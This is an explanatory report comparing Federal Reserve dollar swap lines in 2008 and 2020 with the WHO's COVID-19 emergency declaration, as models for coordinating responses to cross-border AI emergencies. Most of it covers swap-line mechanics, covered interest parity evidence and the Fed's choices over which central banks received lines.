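# Cross-border crisis coordination: Federal Reserve swap lines, the WHO's COVID-19 declaration and AI emergencies

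## The two crises and the terms needed to compare them

Cross-border crisis coordination is the set of arrangements that countries and international bodies use to respond to an emergency no single state can handle alone. Two of these arrangements operated at the same time in early 2020, as COVID-19 spread. The World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations agency for health, dealt with the disease. The Federal Reserve (the Fed), the US central bank, responded when the disease led banks and investors worldwide to rush for dollars.

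The timeline of COVID-19 looks bad for the WHO. On 30 January 2020, its Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, declared a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC). A PHEIC is the formal alarm he can raise under the International Health Regulations (IHR), the binding rules by which states report dangerous outbreaks and the WHO assesses them. According to the WHO's *Statement on the second meeting of the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2020), China then had 7,711 confirmed cases and 18 other countries had 83 between them. Tedros called the outbreak a pandemic 41 days later, on 11 March, when there were more than 118,000 cases in 114 countries. In his speech, he gave "alarming levels of inaction" as one of his reasons (WHO, 2020).

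The Fed's dates are much closer together. On Sunday 15 March, the Fed and five other central banks announced cheaper and longer dollar loans through their swap lines. A swap line is an agreement under which one central bank lends its currency to another in exchange for the borrower's own currency, and the two banks later reverse the exchange at the same rate. The new terms applied from the week of 16 March, according to the Federal Reserve's *Coordinated Central Bank Action to Enhance the Provision of U.S. Dollar Liquidity* (2020). By Wednesday, the European Central Bank (ECB) had drawn $36.3 billion (Brookings, *What are Federal Reserve swap lines?*). On Thursday 19 March, the Fed opened temporary lines to nine more central banks, including those of Brazil, South Korea and Sweden (Federal Reserve, 2020).

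Deciding on a swap line is very different from deciding on a declaration, so the dates alone are not enough to conclude that central bankers are quick and health officials slow.

### Why the world needs the Fed's dollars

A central bank issues a country's money. Commercial banks hold accounts with it, and it can lend to them by adding newly created money to those accounts. This makes it the natural lender of last resort, an institution that lends in a panic when private lenders will not. The ECB can lend euros this way, and the Bank of Japan can lend yen, in whatever amounts their banks need.

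The trouble is that banks all over the world also do business in dollars. Money and Banking's *Central Bank Liquidity Swaps*, a primer by economists, estimates that traders price roughly 40% of world trade in dollars although the United States accounts for only about 10% of that trade. Companies that earn and spend dollars want dollar loans and dollar accounts, and their local banks provide them. In the euro area, trading and other capital market business matters more: Grodzicki, Kalinauskaitė and colleagues (2025), in *US dollar activities of European banks*, name it as the main source of the banks' dollar assets and debts. By 2024 banks based outside the United States owed nearly $18 trillion, equal to more than 60% of US economic output, and that leaves out their obligations under currency derivatives, which are larger still. Borrowers outside the country other than banks had dollar debts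 of $14.7 trillion at the end of March 2026, by the count in the BIS's *Statistical release* (2026). (The BIS, or Bank for International Settlements, is a bank for central banks.)

Dollar funding is the dollars that banks outside the United States borrow, usually for short periods, to pay for their dollar assets. A German bank might lend $100 million to an airline for ten years and fund the loan by borrowing dollars for three months at a time. In normal conditions, it renews its borrowing every quarter. In a panic, its lenders refuse to renew, and the bank must repay $100 million when the three months end, although the airline has ten years to repay. The ECB can provide any amount of euros, but the bank's creditors want dollars. The bank can exchange euros for dollars on the currency market, but dollars become more expensive when other banks are doing the same. It can also sell dollar assets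 for whatever price it can get.

When banks lose dollar funding, they replace part of it through the currency market and shed assets to cover part of the rest. *Central bank swaps offer dollar crisis lifeline to non-U.S. banks*, by Davis, Bacchetta and Van Wincoop, covers 40 large banks in 14 countries between 2003 and 2022 and identifies 22 episodes in which the dollar debts of a country's banks fell by more than a tenth. In those episodes, dollar debts fell by an average of close to 20% and dollar assets by 10%. In the paper's model, forced sales cause losses, which make default more likely and give other creditors a reason to withdraw their funding. A run can also start simply because creditors expect one.

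A foreign central bank can provide only the dollars it already holds or can raise by selling dollar assets, and heavy selling puts more pressure on markets already in trouble. The Fed creates dollars by crediting an account, so the limits on what it lends are legal and political. Its policy-setting body, the Federal Open Market Committee, controls the swap lines and could vote to end them. This makes emergency dollars a chokepoint, a resource that many depend on and one actor can supply or cut off. The BIS's *Foreign currency funding risk and cross-border liquidity* (2026), written by a committee of central bankers, treats transfers within a banking group as the first line of defence against a shortage and central bank facilities as the last. Almost 80% of the jurisdictions it surveyed had some facility for dollars. Outside the United States, such facilities tend to rely on the Fed.

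### The WHO among its member states

The WHO dates from 1948 and answers to its members, whose delegates meet at least once a year in the World Health Assembly. All 196 members and associate members owe annual dues, which depend mainly on the size of their economies, according to the WHO's *Assessed contributions*. The rest of its money comes from voluntary contributions by governments, foundations, other UN agencies and private donors.

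When COVID-19 arrived, the WHO relied mostly on voluntary contributions. By its own account, dues made up only 16% of its budget for 2020 and 2021. They now cover around 40%, according to the European Parliament briefing *World Health Organization at a crossroads* (Leclerc, 2026), but donors still tie more than 85% of the voluntary money to programmes they have chosen. The WHO struggled to redirect funds in time during the pandemic partly because of such restrictions. Its budget for 2020 and 2021 was $5.8 billion, of which $1 billion was for emergency operations. The Fed lent foreign central banks hundreds of billions of dollars in the same period. That comparison somewhat favours the Fed, since it made short loans that were repaid, while the WHO spends its money. The United States, previously the WHO's largest national contributor, announced on 22 January 2026 that its withdrawal was complete,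 according to KFF's *The U.S. Government and the World Health Organization*. Its annual payments had varied between $163 million and $816 million over the preceding decade.

Even with more money, the WHO would have had no authority over governments. It has no power to inspect a site, verify the data a state sends it or punish a state that ignores the rules. Leclerc notes that the IHR bind states in law but depend on them to report and comply. For example, the WHO's statement of 30 January 2020 advised against restrictions on travel and trade. A government that imposed serious ones anyway had to send the WHO its reasons within 48 hours, and the WHO could then ask it to reconsider. The same statement praised China's transparency at some length, and critics later accused the WHO of deferring to Beijing. Because the WHO relies on states' consent to get information, it has an obvious motive to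 be polite, whether or not it went too far in this case.

### The backstop pattern and the alarm pattern

The comparison relies mainly on two labels. In the backstop pattern, modelled on the Fed's swap lines, one institution holds the needed resource, decides alone and supplies it to others. In the alarm pattern, modelled on the WHO's declaration, a central body warns and recommends, while many states hold the means to act. Central bankers call the swap lines a "liquidity backstop", but the pairing of the two labels is original to this report.

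The terms "backstop" and "alarm" describe who holds the means to respond, not how well they perform. The holder of a backstop can refuse to supply it, or supply it only to friends, and Money and Banking discusses the worry that a US administration might use swap lines as leverage over foreign officials. An alarm may be all that a central body can offer. In January 2020 no institution had a stock of anything that could stop the coronavirus. Testing, isolating patients and tracing their contacts could slow it, but the people able to do that worked for national and local governments.

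Neither institution fits its label perfectly. The Fed alone decides whether to lend dollars, but the foreign central bank chooses which of its commercial banks receive them and bears the loss if one fails. The WHO supplies some things itself, such as technical help and emergency aid. Its Director-General also has as much discretion over declaring an emergency as any central banker has over lending. The Emergency Committee, a group of outside experts, advises him, but he makes the final decision. Authority over the response, however, is divided among nearly 200 governments.

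### What counts as an AI emergency

This report uses "AI emergency" to mean a sudden event involving an AI system that threatens severe harm across borders and exceeds one country's capacity to respond. No treaty defines the term, and no international body has adopted a definition.

The closest legal equivalents are definitions of incidents that companies must report to regulators, and these differ. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) compares the European Union's AI Act with SB 53, California's law on advanced models. SB 53 sets numerical thresholds, such as death or serious injury to more than 50 people or over $1 billion in property damage. The AI Act refers to "serious harm to a person's health" but gives developers no usable measure of seriousness. Both definitions mostly cover incidents only after harm has occurred. Under SB 53, even the theft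 of a model's weights, the files that would let a thief run the model, counts as a critical incident only if it leads to death, injury or property damage. International work has not settled the definition either. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, found wide variation on basic points such as whether a near miss qualifies.

The definition above uses the word "threatens" so that it covers risk as well as actual harm. The IHR offer a precedent, because they require a state to report even a single case of smallpox. Gomez and colleagues apply the same logic in their framework, where stolen weights or a developer's loss of control over a model trigger escalation at once. Jon Truby's *The World Is Not Prepared for an AI Emergency* also defines an AI emergency by risk, as an extraordinary event caused by the development, use or malfunction of AI. The IHR definition of a health emergency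 also begins with "extraordinary event", and Truby probably borrowed the phrase deliberately, since the paper cites those rules as a model.

"Sudden" is the more debatable word because it excludes slow harms spread over large populations. By OpenAI's figures, for example, roughly 500,000 weekly ChatGPT users show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. Gomez and colleagues argue that rules built around single events miss this kind of damage, and they are probably right. But when a harm has no starting point, there is no particular moment to lend or sound an alarm, so neither the Fed's case nor the WHO's in 2020 offers much guidance on such harms.

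### Two meanings of "fast"

The speed of a crisis response can mean the time from the first sign of trouble to a decision, or the time from that decision to an effect. People who argue about early 2020 often have different intervals in mind. Critics who say the WHO declared too late are talking about the first interval, while Tedros was talking about the second when he complained of inaction on 11 March.

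For the WHO, the first interval lasted about a month, from the earliest reports at the end of December to 30 January. The second is harder to measure because it has no clear end. Clift (2020), in *Coronavirus*, counts at least 16 countries that announced lockdowns in the week after the pandemic speech, six weeks or more after the formal emergency. The speech may not have caused these lockdowns. Italy had shut down nationally on 9 March, and by then any government could see the virus spreading. Clift finds it hard to believe that the announcement had no effect, and asks whether an earlier one might have brought earlier action. Tedros told his audience that calling the outbreak a pandemic did not change what countries should do.

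For the Fed, the second interval is easy to date, at three days from the announcement of 15 March to the ECB's $36.3 billion. The first is harder to date. The larger decision came in 2013, when the lines to the ECB and four other central banks became permanent, so only the price and length of the loans remained to be decided in March 2020. Some of the effect may even have come before any decision in the crisis. In the model that Davis and colleagues use, a swap line can prevent a self-fulfilling run even if no dollars are lent, because creditors have less reason to pull out when they know that a bank could get dollars.

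Confusing the time taken to reach a decision with the time taken to act on it blames the WHO for weeks that governments spent, and credits the Fed in March 2020 for work it had finished in 2013. The same confusion can arise with plans for AI emergencies. Truby recommends agreeing triggers in advance and cites the nuclear accident treaties, which require rapid notification. Agreed triggers and rapid notification would both shorten the time to a decision. He also cites telecommunications agreements that clear legal barriers so that responders can switch on emergency satellite equipment quickly, but these save time only after someone has decided to act. The draft treaties and modular agreements in Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) would also save time mainly after a decision. The paper argues that improvising everything would probably take too long in an AI crisis,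 so states should have texts ready to use. It concedes that using them would still depend on political will at the time. In his speech of 11 March 2020, Tedros listed "a lack of resolve" alongside shortages of capacity and resources as obstacles to countries' responses.

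## How Federal Reserve swap lines worked in 2008 and 2020

The Fed sends dollars through a swap line only when a foreign central bank draws on it, and that central bank has little reason to draw until its own banks ask for dollars. Each loan therefore starts abroad, usually with an auction of dollars to those banks.

### One loan, from auction to repayment

Suppose the ECB offers dollars for 84 days, one of the two standard lengths in 2020. It holds the auction on a date it has cleared with the Fed. The banks that normally borrow euros from the ECB can bid, and they must put up collateral, such as euro-denominated bonds. Say they bid for $10 billion in total. The ECB asks the Fed for the money only after receiving these bids, and the draw needs the Fed's approval. *The Fed's Central Bank Swap Lines and FIMA Repo Facility* (Choi, Goldberg and colleagues, 2021), written at the New York Fed,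 the regional reserve bank that runs the lines, describes this sequence.

The two central banks then exchange currencies at the market rate. The Fed credits $10 billion to the ECB's account at the New York Fed, and the ECB passes the dollars on to the winning bidders. In return, the ECB credits about €9.1 billion to the Fed's account there, assuming a rate of $1.10 to the euro. The euros earn no interest, and the contract requires the Fed to leave them in the account, so they never reach the euro area's money markets.

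After 84 days, the banks repay the ECB and recover their collateral. The ECB returns the $10 billion with interest and gets its €9.1 billion back. The amounts stay the same even if the euro has dropped to $1.00, because both sides fixed them on the first day. The Fed also earns nothing extra if the dollar falls, according to the Congressional Research Service's *COVID-19*, a briefing for the US Congress.

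The ECB pays interest at the overnight index swap (OIS) rate plus a margin, which has been 0.25 percentage points since March 2020. The OIS rate is roughly what traders expect overnight dollar interest rates to average over the life of the loan. If it is 0.15%, the ECB pays 0.40% a year. Dollar money markets count a year as 360 days, so the interest is $10 billion × 0.40% × 84/360, or about $9.3 million. With the earlier margin of 0.50 percentage points, it would have been about $15.2 million. The ECB normally charges its banks the same rate and makes no profit.

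If one of those banks fails, the ECB sells the collateral, absorbs any loss and still owes the Fed the full amount. The Fed would lose money only if the ECB did not pay. In that case, the Fed would keep the euros, whatever they were then worth.

Early in the crisis, Fed officials considered lending directly to foreign commercial banks against collateral held abroad. Sheets, Truman and Lowery, who all held senior posts at the Fed or the US Treasury in those years, explain in *The Federal Reserve's Swap Lines* (2018) why this looked worse than lending through foreign central banks. The Fed would have had to judge the soundness of banks it hardly dealt with, based on assets it did not know, and carry every loan on its own books. A foreign central bank already supervises or lends to its country's banks, so it can make those judgements faster and better.

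The Fed opens swap lines under section 14 of the Federal Reserve Act, according to the Federal Reserve's *Central Bank Liquidity Swap Lines*. Section 14 covers the Fed's ordinary dealings in financial markets, including those in foreign currency. Emergency lending under section 13(3) requires "unusual and exigent circumstances" and, since 2010, the Treasury Secretary's approval, but swap lines require neither. The Federal Open Market Committee votes to open a line, and the foreign central bank's own board or executives must also agree. The Federal Reserve's *Swap Lines FAQs* (2020) add that the Fed can refuse any individual draw, so even a line with no upper limit does not guarantee the borrower dollars. During the 2008 crisis, Truman proposed that the Fed open a line to the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which would have lent the dollars to poorer countries, but that would have needed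 explicit authority from Congress.

### From $24 billion to almost $600 billion, 2007 to 2009

Dollar funding first tightened in the summer of 2007, as lenders began to worry about losses on American mortgages. European banks had trouble borrowing dollars in the morning, before New York opened. When New York opened, they rushed into the federal funds market, where banks lend to each other overnight. The Fed tries to control the interest rate in that market, but the rate jumped in the New York morning and sank in the afternoon, after Europe had closed. The dollar shortage in Europe was interfering with the Fed's main policy tool.

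On 6 December 2007, the Federal Open Market Committee approved a $20 billion swap line for the ECB. A $4 billion line for the Swiss National Bank followed within days, and the Fed dates the start of the programme to 12 December. Central banks had used swap lines since the 1960s, mostly to prop up exchange rates, and the Fed had briefly opened some after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The 2007 lines were the first used to relieve a prolonged shortage of dollar funding.

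The main alternative was to turn the ECB down. Countries hold reserves of foreign currency for emergencies, and some participants in the debate thought the Europeans should sell theirs first. They also worried that Fed dollars would make foreign central banks careless, or that the announcement would frighten markets by suggesting things were worse than they seemed.

The euro area's own reserves were too small to replace its swap line. Its central banks held foreign currency worth about $200 billion, and the ECB's borrowing from the Fed later exceeded $310 billion. Most other central banks held enough reserves to cover what they eventually borrowed, but to use them they would have had to sell US Treasury securities all at once. Janet Yellen, then president of the San Francisco Fed, told the Federal Open Market Committee in 2009 that such sales spread the disturbance.

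The first lines were small, and they grew slowly. When the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed on 15 September 2008, the ECB could draw up to $55 billion and the Swiss up to $12 billion. Sheets and colleagues give the dates of what came next:

- On 18 September, the Fed added the central banks of Japan, the United Kingdom and Canada.
- On 24 September, it added those of Australia, Sweden, Norway and Denmark.
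- On 29 September, it raised the combined limit to $620 billion, more than nine times the figure of two weeks earlier. Bill Dudley, who ran the New York Fed's market operations, told the committee that day that "things are breaking" despite all the tools in use.
- On 13 and 14 October, it removed the limits for the ECB, the Bank of England, the Swiss National Bank and the Bank of Japan.

New Zealand and, more contentiously, four emerging economies brought the number of lines to 14 by 29 October.

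Removing the limits visibly increased the amounts lent. On 15 October, the ECB lent $170.9 billion in a single operation and the Bank of England $76.3 billion, the largest operations either held in the crisis, according to *Central bank swap lines during the Covid-19 pandemic* (Bahaj and Reis, 2020). The Fed could hardly have allowed this a month earlier, because the dollars it creates end up as deposits that banks hold with it, and a large increase in these deposits pushes the overnight interest rate below the Fed's target. In early October, Congress allowed the Fed to pay interest on the deposits, which gives banks less reason to lend the money out at lower rates. Until then, the Fed had to weigh every increase in the lines against its control of interest rates.

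Lending through the lines rose from $62 billion in mid-September 2008 to $500 billion at the end of October, and it peaked in December. The peak was above $580 billion according to Sheets and colleagues, $586 billion according to *Central Bank Swap Lines* (Bahaj and Reis, 2021), and $598 billion according to Choi and colleagues. The ECB accounted for more than half of the total.

Outstanding loans fell almost as quickly in the first half of 2009. The interest rate was then one percentage point above the OIS rate, which was attractive during the panic but expensive once private lenders returned. The foreign central banks repaid everything on the agreed terms, and the lines closed on 1 February 2010. The Fed reopened five of them in May 2010 because of the debt crisis in the euro area, and those five became permanent in October 2013.

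### March 2020

Central banks made little use of the permanent lines for most of the following years. The Bank of England kept offering dollars every week but never lent more than about $20 million in a single operation between 2011 and 2019. Funding conditions began to worsen at the end of February 2020, but the auctions of 10 and 11 March still attracted almost no bidders. The ECB lent $50 million, and the Bank of England and the Bank of Japan lent practically nothing.

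On the evening of 15 March 2020, the Fed and its five partner central banks announced that they would halve the margin on the loans to 0.25 percentage points and add 84-day loans. The next day, the extra cost of obtaining dollars with yen reached its highest level since 1 October 2008, by the measure in Money and Banking's *Central Bank to the World*. At the next auctions, on 17 and 18 March, the ECB lent banks $36.3 billion for seven days and $75.8 billion for 84 days. Together, the ECB, the Bank of England and the Bank of Japan lent almost $160 billion. The dollars arrived on Thursday 19 March, four days after the announcement.

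Four days were enough because the contracts and accounts already existed, the banks knew the rules, and an auction was already due that week. The six central banks could also change the timetable at short notice. On Friday 20 March, they moved their auctions of seven-day loans from weekly to daily, starting the following Monday (Federal Reserve, *Coordinated central bank action to further enhance the provision of U.S. dollar liquidity*, 2020). On 24 March, the Bank of Japan lent $89 billion in two operations, exceeding the previous daily record of $50 billion from October 2008.

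Dollars took longer to arrive through the nine temporary lines of 19 March, although all nine central banks had held lines in 2008. Denmark and Norway held their first auctions on 26 March and Singapore on 27 March, and the money arrived on 30 and 31 March. The first dollars reached South Korea and Mexico in April. The terms were also less generous. Banks in the euro area could borrow any amount at the fixed margin of 0.25 percentage points over the OIS rate, while banks in Singapore had to bid against each other for a limited sum and paid an average margin of one percentage point in one three-month auction.

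Total lending peaked at $449 billion in late May 2020. The Bank of Japan and the ECB accounted for about 82% of that. Lending through all the temporary lines combined never passed $50 billion, compared with $96 billion in the 2008 crisis, and some central banks did not use theirs. The Bank of Canada has had a line since 2008 and has never drawn on it.

### Dollars against Treasuries

Most of the world's central banks had no swap line, and many of them sold Treasuries in March 2020, something Yellen had warned about. Foreign official holdings at the Fed fell by almost $150 billion in March and another $70 billion in April. Foreign central banks' overnight cash at the Fed rose by nearly $70 billion in March, so some had sold securities as a precaution, to hold dollars they did not yet need. Buyers were already scarce, and many observers thought the sales worsened the strains in the Treasury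 market.

On 31 March, the Federal Reserve (2020) announced a repo facility for foreign and international monetary authorities (FIMA). The facility, available from 6 April, lends them dollars against Treasuries. In each repo, or repurchase agreement, a foreign central bank sells the Fed some of the Treasuries in its New York Fed account, receives slightly less than their market value in cash, and buys them back the next day at a price that includes interest. It can renew the loan daily, and the Fed revalues the securities each time. The original rate was 0.25 percentage points above what the Fed paid banks on their deposits, more than a private repo would cost in calm conditions. The Federal Reserve's *FIMA Repo Facility FAQs* (2020) state that most account holders could apply, subject to the Fed's approval.

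The committee had considered a similar facility for emerging economies in October 2008. It preferred swap lines, partly because a repo facility would have been a weaker backstop and would have lacked the prestige of the arrangement that rich countries had. A country also can't borrow more dollars through a repo facility than its Treasuries are worth. But a repo facility is safer for the Fed, because if the borrower defaults, the Fed keeps US government debt instead of a foreign currency.

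| | Standing swap lines | Temporary swap lines | FIMA repo facility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borrowers | Five central banks | Nine central banks | Foreign official account holders that the Fed approves |
| What the Fed receives | Foreign currency | Foreign currency | US Treasuries |
| Limit | None | $60 billion or $30 billion each | The borrower's Treasuries at the New York Fed, or a lower individual limit |
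| Length of loan | Up to 88 days | Up to 88 days | Overnight, renewable |
| 2020 announcement | 15 March (new terms) | 19 March | 31 March |
| First dollars available | 19 March | 30 March | 6 April |

Hardly anyone borrowed from the repo facility in 2020 or 2021, but Choi and colleagues think it helped because central banks that knew they could raise cash overnight had less reason to sell Treasuries. Foreign official investors returned to Treasuries by the second week of April 2020. But the Fed was also acting more directly in the Treasury market, so nobody can say how much of the recovery was due to the facility. The facility became permanent in July 2021, and the nine temporary swap lines expired at the end of that year.

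### Covered interest parity and the ceiling

To judge whether the lines worked, economists need a measure of how scarce dollars were. Most use deviations from covered interest parity.

A bank in Frankfurt that wants dollars for a year can borrow them directly, or it can borrow euros, change them into dollars, and sign a contract on the same day that fixes the rate for changing the money back. The second method uses a foreign exchange swap, a private transaction structured like a central bank swap line. Suppose dollar loans cost 1%, euro loans cost nothing, and a euro buys $1. If the contract lets the bank buy each euro back for $1.01, dollars cost it 1% either way. Covered interest parity is the condition that the two costs are equal.

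In a panic, direct lenders stop lending, and many banks turn to the second route at once. The price of buying back a euro might rise to $1.015. Dollars then cost 1.5% that way, and the extra half a percentage point is the deviation from parity. Before 2007, deviations rarely exceeded 0.1 percentage points for more than a few days, because traders could easily profit from a larger gap by borrowing dollars directly and supplying them through swaps. Since then, the capital and unsecured funding this trade requires have often cost too much for traders to close the gap.

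A swap line brings in a supplier without those constraints. Bahaj and Reis prove that it puts a ceiling on the deviation, by working through a trade open to any bank that can use the line. The bank borrows dollars from its central bank, which charges the OIS rate plus the margin. It supplies them in the private swap market and receives its own currency in return, which it deposits at the central bank until the swap ends. The trade earns the deviation from parity. It costs the margin, plus any shortfall between the central bank's deposit rate and its main policy rate. If the deviation were larger than those two costs combined, banks could make money at almost no risk, and they would keep supplying dollars until the gap closed. Hence:

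deviation ≤ (swap line rate − dollar OIS rate) + (local policy rate − local deposit rate)

In Britain, the second bracket was zero from March 2009 because the Bank of England paid its policy rate on deposits. The ceiling for the pound therefore equalled the margin, which was one percentage point until late 2011 and half a point afterwards.

A swap line can also help banks that never use it, because a bank negotiating with a currency dealer gets a better price if it could credibly borrow from its central bank instead. A lower margin should therefore reduce the average deviation as well as the highest ones.

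### What happened when the Fed cut the price

This is nearly impossible to test on the 2008 crisis. The Fed expanded the lines because markets were getting worse, so a simple comparison would make the lines look harmful or useless. Bahaj and Reis call the task "hopeless" and instead study a decision made in calmer conditions.

On 30 November 2011, the Fed announced that it would cut the margin from 1 to 0.5 percentage points, starting on 5 December. The cut was broadly a response to trouble in the euro area, but its exact date came out of long negotiations with other central banks. The one-week deviations that the study measures do not appear in the transcripts of the committee's meeting, where members also debated a smaller cut, to 0.75 points. Newspaper coverage suggests that markets did not expect the cut.

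Bahaj and Reis compared the five currencies whose central banks had swap lines (the euro, pound, yen, Swiss franc and Canadian dollar) with five whose lines had lapsed in 2010 (the Australian and New Zealand dollars and the Danish, Norwegian and Swedish crowns). They collected about 288,000 price quotes from the week before the announcement and from the days after banks received the first cheaper dollars. The average deviation for currencies with swap lines fell by 0.28 points relative to the other group. The drop was 0.59 points among the most expensive tenth of quotes, where a lower ceiling should have a larger effect.

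The exact numbers are uncertain, partly because the hundreds of thousands of quotes come from only ten currencies. Deviations in the comparison group also rose during those two weeks, which accounts for part of the relative fall. On 8 December, the ECB announced large long-term loans to its own banks, which alone could have eased the pressure on the euro. Without the euro, the average effect is 0.21 points and remains statistically significant. With only European currencies, it shrinks to 0.12 points and is no longer statistically significant, though the effect on the most expensive quotes remains.

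Their second test is more convincing because it doesn't depend on a policy change. Between 2016 and early 2019, deviations rose sharply at the end of most quarters, when banks adjust their accounts for regulators. The swap lines then operated once a week, on dates known months ahead. If the ceiling is real, deviations should exceed it only between operations. As predicted, the spikes began just after banks had bid in the second-to-last operation of the quarter and collapsed when the dollars from the last one arrived. For the euro, no breach of the ceiling in the sample lasted through an operation. The pattern is weaker for the yen, perhaps because the Bank of Japan takes a day longer to pay out.

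Galati and Nelson find in *Central Bank Swap Lines and CIP Deviations* that central banks used the lines mainly when American money markets were under strain, and much less when the trouble was confined to currency swaps. The persistent deviations of the calmer years did not lead to significantly more borrowing. This fits a facility priced for emergencies, since banks have no reason to pay the margin when the deviation is well below the ceiling.

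Cheaper swap lines also changed what banks bought. In the five days after the November 2011 announcement, banks from countries with a swap line shifted towards dollar corporate bonds, relative to other banks and to bonds in other currencies. Across the 19 such banks in the sample, the increase was about $230 million, or 4.8% of their trading in those days. Bahaj and Reis read this as evidence that a lender of last resort encourages investment. The finding should also worry anyone who shares the objection of December 2007, because banks that expect emergency dollars take on more dollar business, which increases their need for such help.

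### The evidence from the two crises

Most of the evidence for 2008 concerns timing. A study by Allen and Moessner, summarised by Sheets and colleagues, found that the premium for dollars fell substantially only after 13 October, when the Fed removed the limits. This suggests that the Fed lent too little in the first ten months. But several governments announced bank rescues on almost the same days, and the study cannot fully separate the effects of the two.

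South Korea allows a cleaner comparison because its central bank lent its banks dollars both from its own reserves and from its Fed swap line. Baba and Shim found that loans from the Fed line reduced stress in the won-dollar swap market but loans from reserves did not. They argue that investors can see that lending out reserves leaves a country with less to cover its other foreign debts, whereas dollars from the Fed are additional to its reserves.

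In 2020, deviations for the currencies with permanent lines stayed under the ceiling until 12 March, the day of the last weekly payout before the new terms. They jumped on Friday 13 March and rose further on Monday, even though the Fed had announced cheaper dollars the night before. They fell below the new ceiling only once the dollars had arrived, and stayed there after daily auctions began on 23 March, though the yen again took longer. Bahaj and Reis also looked at four currencies without a line (the Chinese yuan, the Taiwan and Hong Kong dollars and the Indian rupee) and found no clear relief by 27 March. With only four weeks of data, other differences between the countries could explain the contrast.

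The New York Fed's research also showed that payouts mattered more than announcements. Studies collected by Choi and colleagues found that payouts from the daily auctions lowered the cost of one-week dollar funding, while the announcements of 15 and 19 March did not lower the cost of dollars significantly more for the currencies they covered than for others. Over the longer period from 19 March to 4 April, in a sample of 21 currencies, those with access to a swap line showed significantly less strain. By June, average costs had returned to pre-pandemic levels for all groups of currencies. Persi, in *US dollar funding tensions and central bank swap lines during the COVID-19 crisis*, similarly found from records of individual transactions that the ECB's dollar loans helped the market for euro-dollar swaps.

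This fits poorly with the idea that a swap line can stop a run before anyone borrows. The model of Davis and colleagues may describe a permanent line in normal times, when creditors have little reason to doubt that dollars will be available. Once a run had started, as in March 2020, banks seem to have wanted actual dollars. The Scandinavian currencies and the Singapore dollar are a partial exception. Their deviations fell sharply after the Fed announced the new lines, a week before the first auction, but they might have fallen anyway as markets calmed.

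Some of the dollars ended up back in the United States. In March 2020, American companies worried about running short of cash drew heavily on their credit lines with banks, including the US branches of foreign banks. The branches got the dollars to honour those commitments from their parent banks. Branches whose parents could borrow through a permanent swap line received more than those whose parents could not. Early in the previous crisis, by contrast, branches in New York had sent dollars to their parents in Europe. The Fed has always justified the swap lines by their benefit to US households and firms, which was unusually direct in this case.

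### Where the dollars did not reach

Many of the institutions that needed dollars in 2020 were not banks. Japanese life insurers, for example, owned large amounts of American securities and wanted protection against swings in the exchange rate. Insurers, investment funds and companies generally could not bid at a central bank's dollar auction, so they had to wait for banks to pass the money on. The Fed could supply unlimited dollars to the ECB, but it could not make banks lend them to insurers. According to market participants, banks filled their own reserves first. As a result, the cost of three-month dollars stayed high for some time after the auctions had lowered the cost of one-week dollars.

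The swap lines' margin of 0.25 percentage points was low enough to end the dollar shortage, but for a few weeks it was too low to discourage borrowing by those who weren't short of dollars. The Banque de France reports that the euro's deviation from parity changed sign in April 2020, and obtaining dollars through currency swaps became cheaper than borrowing them in American money markets. Banks and other traders took advantage of the gap.

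A swap line also does not cover losses. It provides loans of at most three months, against collateral, to banks whose own central bank will take the risk. If a bank's loans to airlines and hotels have gone bad, borrowed dollars only give it time to raise new capital. The pandemic was destroying real income in the spring of 2020, and governments, not central banks, had to decide who would bear the loss.

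The lines also calm markets less if borrowers doubt that the Fed will approve the next draw. The Federal Reserve says the five permanent lines are still open, but Brookings reports that some foreign officials worry that the Fed might not provide dollars in a future crisis. Jerome Powell, then the Fed's chair, told a conference of central bankers on 30 June 2025 that it was still prepared to use the lines where "it's within our legal authorities".

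## Which countries got dollars and who decided

The Fed turned down at least seven central banks that asked for swap lines during the 2008 crisis, according to Sahasrabuddhe's *Bankers' Trust* (2025), a study of personal ties between central bankers. Terms varied among the 14 that got lines.

| Terms | Central banks |
|---|---|
| No limit | Euro area, Japan, Switzerland, United Kingdom |
| Fixed limit | Australia, Canada, Denmark, New Zealand, Norway, Sweden |
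| Limit of $30 billion, in draws of up to $5 billion that each needed approval | Brazil, Mexico, Singapore, South Korea |
| No line | Chile, Dominican Republic, Iceland, India, Indonesia, Peru, Turkey |

In March 2020, the same 14 central banks had lines as in the 2008 crisis. Few people at the Fed in 2009, eleven years earlier, would have taken that for granted. Nathan Sheets, who ran the Fed's international finance division during the 2008 crisis and later co-wrote the history cited above, told the committee that a country whose line had lapsed would have a weaker claim if the next crisis came eight or ten years later.

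### Two votes in the autumn of 2008

The Federal Reserve could decide to expand existing swap lines in an hour. Its *Conference Call of the Federal Open Market Committee on September 29, 2008* (2008) records a call that began at nine in the morning, an hour before the New York Fed planned to announce the outcome. The committee considered raising the combined limit for nine central banks from $290 billion to $620 billion. A subcommittee already had the authority to do this, but Ben Bernanke, then the Fed's chair, wanted the full committee to agree to such a large increase, and all ten voting members did. When one participant asked what could go wrong, Bernanke replied that the loans had "zero credit risk" because the borrowers were other central banks.

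A month later, the Federal Open Market Committee discussed swap lines for Brazil, Mexico, Singapore and South Korea at much greater length. The discussion takes up more than 20 pages of the full transcript, the Federal Reserve's *Meeting of the Federal Open Market Committee on October 28-29, 2008* (2008). At the same meeting, the committee approved $15 billion for New Zealand without discussion.

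Jeffrey Lacker, president of the Richmond Fed, asked what Bernanke should tell Congress if it asked how the Fed had chosen the countries. Sheets gave three criteria. The economy had to be large and important to the financial system. Its policies had to be sound, so that its troubles came mainly from contagion. And a swap line had to have a real chance of helping. Brazil, Mexico and South Korea each had an annual output of around $1 trillion, and Singapore was a major financial centre. Sheets admitted that any cut-off would be somewhat arbitrary.

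He used Iceland to explain the third criterion. Iceland had asked for $1 billion to $2 billion, equal to 5 to 10% of its annual output. Its banks owed about $170 billion, and their creditors had lost confidence in them. The staff recommended against the swap line because they concluded that one of that size could not stop a run on debts roughly 100 times as large.

The four successful applicants had to accept conditions that the richer countries did not. They had to announce that they had drawn on their lines and how they had distributed the dollars. If one of them failed to repay, the New York Fed could take other assets it kept there. Switzerland, meanwhile, was planning to use its line to help finance the purchase of up to $60 billion of assets from a single troubled bank. James Bullard of the St. Louis Fed asked whether Brazil could do the same. Sheets said no, because he was not prepared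 to give the four countries "carte blanche".

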